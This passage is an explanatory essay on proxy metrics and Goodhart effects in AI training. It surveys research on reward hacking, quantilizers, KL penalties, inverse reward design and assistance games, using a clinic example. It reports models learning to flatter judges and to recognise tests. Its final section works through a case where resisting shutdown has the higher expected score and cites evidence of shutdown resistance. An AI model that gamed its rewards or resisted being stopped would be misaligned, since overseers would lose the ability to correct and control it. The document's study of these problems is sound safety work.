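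Zenan Huang and colleagues used more than 10,000 sets of criteria in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), but their model still learned to open with flattery and praise its own answers, which the judge rewarded. They studied the high-scoring answers and added criteria that penalized these tricks. This worked because they could recognize the tricks once they looked. But a criterion can only penalize a fault that somebody has thought of, and a model produces far more answers during training than people can read.

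### A score that moves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a fixed score drives omitted features to their minimum, also proposed a remedy in which the person keeps changing which features the score counts. At each stage, she works out how much true value each feature adds per unit of budget, called its sensitivity. The score then counts only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system must leave all the others unchanged.

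Suppose fitness, comfort and sleep are equally valuable, and the budget is 2^fitness + 2^comfort + 2^sleep ≤ 24. A patient starts with fitness at 4, comfort at 2 and sleep at 2, for a total of 8. The table shows a simplified version of the method, which maximizes the sum of two features and then chooses a new pair.

| Features in the score | Fitness | Comfort | Sleep | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
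| Start | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Fitness and comfort | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 8.64 |
| Fitness and sleep | 2.81 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 8.94 |
| Comfort and sleep | 2.81 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 8.98 |

The best possible result is 3 for each feature, a total of 9. The patient gets very close to this even though the score never counts more than two features.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this method needs. Any feature may enter the score at some stage, so the clinic must be able to measure all of them. To find the sensitivities, it must know how each feature affects true value and hold the others constant, which is hard if it can't see them. The proof also relies on Compactness, the condition that excludes any goal with a worst possible value.

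Because of these objections, the method fails as a general solution. In the example, a clinic that knew all the sensitivities could go straight to 3, 3 and 3. But the method mainly requires knowing which features are most and least worth improving. A patient may be able to say that sleep is now her biggest problem without putting a value on it. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm.

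### Do agents outgrow their evaluations?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that AI developers are bound to fall behind, because every tool they give an agent adds more kinds of quality to check. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
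- The agent has a limited amount of effort.
- Tools interact. With T tools there are at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs of tools that affect each other.

The first four imply that the agent neglects whatever the evaluation omits, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent's behavior depends half on the evaluation and half on the true goal, it gives the covered dimension twice the weight of the other and spends 80% of its effort there. Total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

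Under the fifth axiom, coverage shrinks as the number of tools grows. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developer can run five checks per tool. Going from 10 tools to 100 raises the number of dimensions from 55 to 5,050 but the number of checks only from 50 to 500, so coverage falls from 91% to about 10%. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of reward hacking grows "without bound".

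Low coverage needn't mean a large loss, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with two dimensions, the agent loses 0.073 of quality. If we increase the number of dimensions to 10,000 and still check only one, coverage falls from 50% to 0.01%, and the loss falls to 0.005. The agent wastes only a limited amount of effort on the checked dimension and divides the rest correctly among the others. With these numbers, the share of quality lost is greatest, at 5.7%, when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. If a developer's evaluation covers less than that, adding a few more checks would make the agent's work slightly worse.

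The second axiom is also questionable, because one number can depend on many dimensions. Wang and Huang say that a single overall score covers only one dimension, since it is only one number. But a score that added up every dimension with the right weights would also be a single number, and maximizing it would give the best possible result. Developers may never be able to build such a score, but we can't conclude that from the number of outputs the evaluator produces.

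As for the fifth axiom, the number of dimensions depends on how finely someone divides up quality, as the paper admits. It says this doesn't affect the results as long as some dimension goes unchecked. That is true of the result that unchecked dimensions are neglected, but the claim that coverage shrinks depends on the number of dimensions. Many interactions between tools may also be trivial, or improve automatically when the agent uses each tool well.

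The worry behind the argument is still reasonable, since an agent that can edit files, send messages and spend money can cause damage through combinations of actions that nobody tested. The paper proposes giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation ignores. This is a good test, but the paper reports no experiments of its own.

### Hiding the measure

People have to run schools, clinics and AI companies before these questions are settled. Manheim treats designing measures as an engineering problem in which every safeguard has drawbacks. An organization can keep its measure secret, so that people who want a reward have to work toward the goal itself. But the measure can leak, people can work out what earned last year's rewards, and those who don't understand the goal won't know what to work toward. The organization can also decide some of the weights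 afterward and discount any measure that people have gamed, but then staff wait longer for feedback and may suspect favoritism.

The clinic can also choose the measure at random. Suppose a nurse could fake one rating at a cost of 3 and earn a bonus of 10. If the clinic bases the bonus on one of four ratings picked at random, faking one earns her only 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs her. Work that really improves a patient's health often raises several ratings at once, so it is still worthwhile. Paying a quarter of the bonus for each of the four ratings would have the same average effect, so the main advantage of choosing at random is that the clinic has to measure only one.

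Choosing a rating at random for each attempt does little to restrain an AI system in training, because over many thousands of attempts the system learns to maximize the average of the ratings, as if the developer had added them up. Secrecy is more useful, provided the developer keeps some tests out of training entirely. It is less effective with models that can recognize when they are being tested.

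### Narrowing the task

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames recent security breaches by AI agents on training that relentlessly optimizes imperfect numerical measures, such as user approval and task completion. He suspects that each round of such training distorts the model's behavior elsewhere because it alters the whole model, and he calls the result "distorted intelligence". He favors simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

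A simple measure can still be easy to game. A factory judged on the number of nails it makes can produce many tiny, useless ones. In this proposal, confining the system to a defined domain probably reduces harm more than keeping the score simple does, because a system with fewer powers has fewer ways to harm what the score omits. But some defined domains are hard to score. A legal model judged on how many contracts it completes could still leave out a clause that its client needs.

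Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that confining AI to safe domains would stifle experiments and leave discovery to a few organizations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people already do with one another's faults. This approach suits harms that are quick to notice and easy to reverse, like those from the flattering version of ChatGPT, but it would have done little for the patients at the English eye clinic, who couldn't get their sight back.

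### Checking the measure itself

Gasser and colleagues want regulators to spend less effort on enforcing scores and more on checking whether the scores are still valid. Each major evaluation would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. Evaluators with different incentives would check one another, and people affected by a system would help decide what counts as harm. Reviewers would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores or improvements on a test that don't appear in real use.

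They compare the present situation to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was misshapen by about two microns when NASA launched it in 1990. The contractor had tested the mirror very precisely but with a faulty instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

The claim that every measure decays under enough pressure is too strong. Blood pressure remained a useful target in SPRINT even though doctors worked hard to lower it. An expiry date is still sensible, since a measure that works can pass its review. Telling everyone what the reviewers look for makes the review easier to game, which is why Manheim sometimes prefers secrecy. A review also needs better evidence to compare the score with, so it faces a milder version of Neth's objection to the moving proxy.

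The objection is weaker because reviewers don't need to measure everyone. The clinic couldn't interview all its patients at length every week, but it could interview 30 randomly chosen high scorers once a year. If one high scorer in ten is actually doing badly, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The interviewer would still have to recognize the problem, perhaps by asking the woman with the bad knee whether she does her own shopping.

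## Does it help to push less hard, or to leave the goal uncertain?

A clinic that can't find a better score can use the one it has more cautiously, either by pushing it up less hard or by having its AI system treat it as evidence of what the clinic wants. The "Goldilocks" result gives some hope for the first approach, but the clinic can't learn from it how light the push has to be.

### When to stop raising the score

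*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule based on geometry. It treats each policy as a point whose position depends on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in which the score rises, and the limits on what the system can do are flat walls. The system first moves straight in the reward's direction. When it reaches a wall, it has to slide along it, which raises the score less for the same amount of change. Each new wall turns it further from the original direction.

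The designer supplies an angle θ, the most by which the true goal's uphill direction could differ from the score's. Training stops as soon as

gain in score per unit of change < sin θ × gain when climbing straight up

To see why, suppose the system is moving at an angle φ to the score's uphill direction. In the worst case, the true goal's uphill direction is at an angle θ on the other side of the score's, so the system is moving at an angle of φ + θ to the true goal's direction. The move can lower the true reward only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

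Suppose the clinic is sure that θ is at most 30 degrees, so sin θ is at most 0.5. The first changes to a patient's plan raise her score by 1 point per unit of change. Once she has no spare time left, further changes raise it by 0.8 per unit, and later ones by 0.4. Under the rule, the clinic should accept the changes worth 0.8 and stop before those worth 0.4. Those last changes would lower the true value of her plan by 0.11 per unit in the worst case and raise it by 0.80 in the best case, so the rule gives up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss.

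Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the kind and size of world. The loss was smaller when the score was close to the true goal.

If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and training can do as much damage as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly. In the clinic example, doctors would assess the full results of many different plans. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the system takes each action in each situation, which would take a lot of computation for a large system. Karwowski and colleagues report no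 test on language models.

### Staying close to trusted behavior

Developers already penalize language models for moving away from their original behavior, and *Correlated Proxies* shows how strong such a penalty should be. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true goal under the base policy, which for the clinic is its present care. For a single choice of plan, the paper's theorem says that

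gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Here χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the system has moved. To calculate it, work out how many times likelier each plan is under the new system than under the old one, average that ratio over the new system's plans, and subtract 1.

Suppose the clinic's correlation is 0.71, its scores follow a normal distribution, and it picks at random from the better-scoring half of its doctors' plans. Each of those plans becomes twice as likely, so χ² is 1. The score rises by 0.80, and the formula guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.13. If the clinic instead picks from the top tenth, the score rises by 1.75, but χ² is 9 and the formula guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 0.52. The correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to guarantee any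 improvement here. The formula's bound is very cautious, since with the independent normal errors of the earlier examples, picking from the top tenth would raise true value by 1.24.

The paper turns the formula into a training penalty. Unlike the usual penalty based on KL distance, it grows with the ratio of likelihoods instead of the logarithm of that ratio, so it reacts much more strongly to rare outputs with enormous scores, the case where a KL penalty can fail. It also compares the situations a system brings about, not just its actions. One experiment used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes and a score that gave more weight to saving money on insulin than to health. The system gave only slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions looked much like those of the base policy, but the patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

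The table shows the true reward in four of the paper's tests, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Score with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | New penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
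| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

With insulin, the new penalty achieved about 86% of the possible improvement on the base policy, while the usual penalty achieved none. With pandemic restrictions, the new penalty achieved only about 11%. The two penalties did almost equally well on the language model, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. That test involved single replies, for which comparing situations and comparing actions are equivalent. The new penalty might matter more for agents that work through many steps, but the paper's experiments don't include any, and they predate current models.

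These figures also make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because each method is reported at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A clinic couldn't choose the strength that way. It would have to calculate it from r, which it would need to estimate by assessing the true value of a sample of ordinary plans.

### Picking at random from the top tenth

A designer who knows even less can use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring share of an ordinary set of options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives one example of such a set, actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The clinic's set could be the plans its doctors would write.

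A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% never chooses a plan outside that group, and it chooses each plan inside it ten times as often as the doctors would. So no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its harm. As long as no plan's harm is negative, multiplying every probability by at most ten multiplies the sum by at most ten:

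expected harm when picking from the top 10% ≤ 10 × expected harm of ordinary plans

When one draft in a hundred told the patient to walk through the pain, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 drafts gave her such a plan 63% of the time. Picking at random from the top 10% would do so only 10% of the time. The clinic only needs to know that it could tolerate ten times the harm its doctors already do, not which plans are harmful or why the score overrates them. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score.

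Best-of-n has a similar limit, because a plan is at most n times as likely to appear among n drafts as in one. A developer who keeps the best of ten drafts therefore already has the tenfold guarantee, at least for a single choice.

Repeated choices weaken the tenfold limit on a quantilizer's risk. Suppose that one ordinary weekly plan in 20 is very strenuous, and that three such weeks in a row would injure the patient. If doctors choose each week's plan independently, the injury happens in one of every 8,000 three-week periods. If all the strenuous plans are in the top tenth, a quantilizer picking at random from that tenth chooses a strenuous plan half the time, and the injury happens in one of every eight periods. The clinic could restore the tenfold limit by picking a whole three-week program at random from the top tenth of such programs. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly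 in repeated games.

The limit also covers only harm, so it doesn't protect benefits that the score doesn't measure. Suppose one in a hundred doctors' plans includes a scan that finds a tumor early. A scan adds no steps, so those plans may never reach the top tenth, in which case the quantilizer would stop ordering scans. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can *under*rate an option. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitating the ordinary behavior has a guarantee.

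Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including one with a robot that was meant to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. A system that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1% of human demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Learning from a few hundred examples may have introduced errors that the theory doesn't cover.

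Researchers have tested a close relative, "soft" best-of-n, on newer models. It gives high-scoring drafts a better chance of being chosen without always taking the highest. Khalaf and colleagues studied it for language models, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without any selection, the robots completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 candidates and a well-chosen softness, that rose by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. Choosing the right softness therefore requires tests in which somebody can see whether the robot did the task safely.

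*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual ones, without changing the selection rule. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for strange ones, though a strange answer may also be unusually good.

### Treating the score as evidence

In all of these methods, the score remains the system's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the score as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that maximizes the reward may drive through it.

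Their robot assumes instead that she chose a reward that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior it produces in those places)

A larger β means more confidence in the designer's skill. Those places contained no lava, so a goal that penalizes lava explains her choice just as well as one that doesn't. The robot's estimate of her preference about lava therefore remains uncertain.

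Suppose the clinic designed its score for patients with sound knees. For them, the best plan is the same whether the clinic cares only about steps or also about pain, so its choice of score can't tell the system which goal it has. For the woman with the bad knee, the answer matters:

| Plan | Value if only steps matter | Value if pain matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 steps | 9 | 1 |
| 4,000 steps | 4 | 3 |

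If both goals are equally likely, the 9,000-step plan is worth 5 on average and the 4,000-step plan 3.5, so a system that maximizes average value will still tell her to walk 9,000 steps. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the system cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is 4,000 steps.

In simple maps, this method reliably kept the robot out of the lava. It worked less well when the robot first sorted everything it saw into the terrain types the designer knew about, because the robot could then mistake lava for the target. The method also made the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. In the clinic, such a system would avoid any treatment the designers hadn't considered, however good it was. The designer must also say which situations she had in mind and supply a set of possible goals that includes something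 close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method only in simulated grids.

They expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, built a version that asks her to compare possible rewards, choosing the comparisons that would reveal the most about her goal. It did substantially better than the original in test environments.

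### Systems that ask

Asking would also help the woman with the bad knee. If the system could find out which goal was right before choosing her plan, it would get 9 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 6 instead of 5. The question is worth asking unless the time and annoyance outweigh that 1-point gain.

An assistance game generalizes this reasoning. A person and an AI system act together and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The system can learn from both what she does and what she tells it. It gains nothing by fooling her, because its reward depends on her actual goal rather than her ratings.

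Researchers had solved only toy versions of this problem until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the plan of the house, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals. It predicted the plan and the person's next moves, then searched for helpful actions. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. People rated its help 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

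During training, the researchers could compare each block with the finished house, so the true goal was unknown to the assistant but easy to state. Nobody has a plan like that for a patient's health. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models with assistance games by having a second language model judge whether the user's task was complete, but its judgment would be another proxy.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to existing language models without further training. The model lists several things the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if that is worth the user's effort. On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask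 questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also asked less when users could easily correct a mistake, which is sensible when the mistake is buying the wrong milk, but it should still ask when a mistake could mean giving someone the wrong drug.

Without the method, reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-mini, asked fewer questions when they had more effort to spend. They seem to have spent it on improving their answers rather than on deciding whether to ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) is more encouraging. When people gave ambiguous instructions for placing a piece, all three models tested asked more often when their own beliefs were more uncertain, and GPT-5 asked by far the most.

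### When the system is confidently wrong

A system that asks only when its confidence is low won't ask when it is confident but wrong. If the clinic's system is 90% confident that only steps matter, learning the answer is worth 0.2 points to it. At 99% the value falls to 0.02, so even a quick question may seem a waste of the patient's time. Skipping the question is efficient if the system's confidence is justified, but a bad model of the clinic can produce the same 99%. If the system assigns zero probability to pain mattering, the patient's complaint can't raise that probability, and the system will attribute it to something else, such as a bad mood.

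One reply is to give the system a wider range of possible goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let a language model propose goals in ordinary words, which covers far more than a fixed formula with adjustable weights. Their assistant still did reasonably well when given an inaccurate model of the user, but this mainly tests mistakes about how people answer questions. It doesn't show what happens when the right goal is never proposed, and all the users were simulated. Another reply is to make the system keep asking or accept corrections however confident it is. That would protect the patient, but it gives up the idea that uncertainty alone will make the system defer.

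### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule he calls "chill optimization". The clinic builds the best score it can and starts raising it. When things get worse overall, it stops, builds a better score and tries again. This requires much less knowledge than the earlier methods, because the clinic only has to know whether patients are getting better or worse. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since raising a bad score can do harm from the start.

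In the two-feature example, the patient's true value rose to 6.58 and then fell in three stages to 4.25. A clinic that noticed the first fall immediately could go back to the plan worth 6.58. But if each stage takes a month and news of her condition arrives two months late, she will be at 4.25 before the clinic learns of the first fall.

Small declines are also hard to see. Suppose patients rate their lives from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the average falls by 0.2. The clinic would have to survey about 800 patients before the change and another 800 after it to detect this decline by the standard it used for fitness readings. Even then, as Neth points out, something else, such as a hard winter, might have caused the decline. The clinic could deal with this by leaving a randomly chosen group on their old plans. ACCORD's researchers had such a group but still took three and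 a half years to abandon the strict blood sugar target.

The system must also let people stop it. If it is certain that only steps matter, it will count a switch from 9,000 steps to 4,000 as a loss of 5 points. If it is uncertain, it has some reason to accept the switch, because the clinic may have information it lacks. But even a low rate of mistakes by the clinic can outweigh that reason. Suppose the system assigns a 10% probability to pain mattering, and that the clinic would certainly stop it in that case. Accepting the stop gains 2 points if pain matters and loses 5 if it doesn't. If the clinic would also stop it by mistake in more than about 4% of the cases where only steps matter, resisting has the higher expected score.

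Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He argues that it is still probably easier to get AI systems to accept being shut down than to build the best possible score for every situation. If a system only drafts weekly plans, the clinic can stop using them. If it can also order drugs and book operations, staff will need a way to cancel the orders and bookings without its cooperation.
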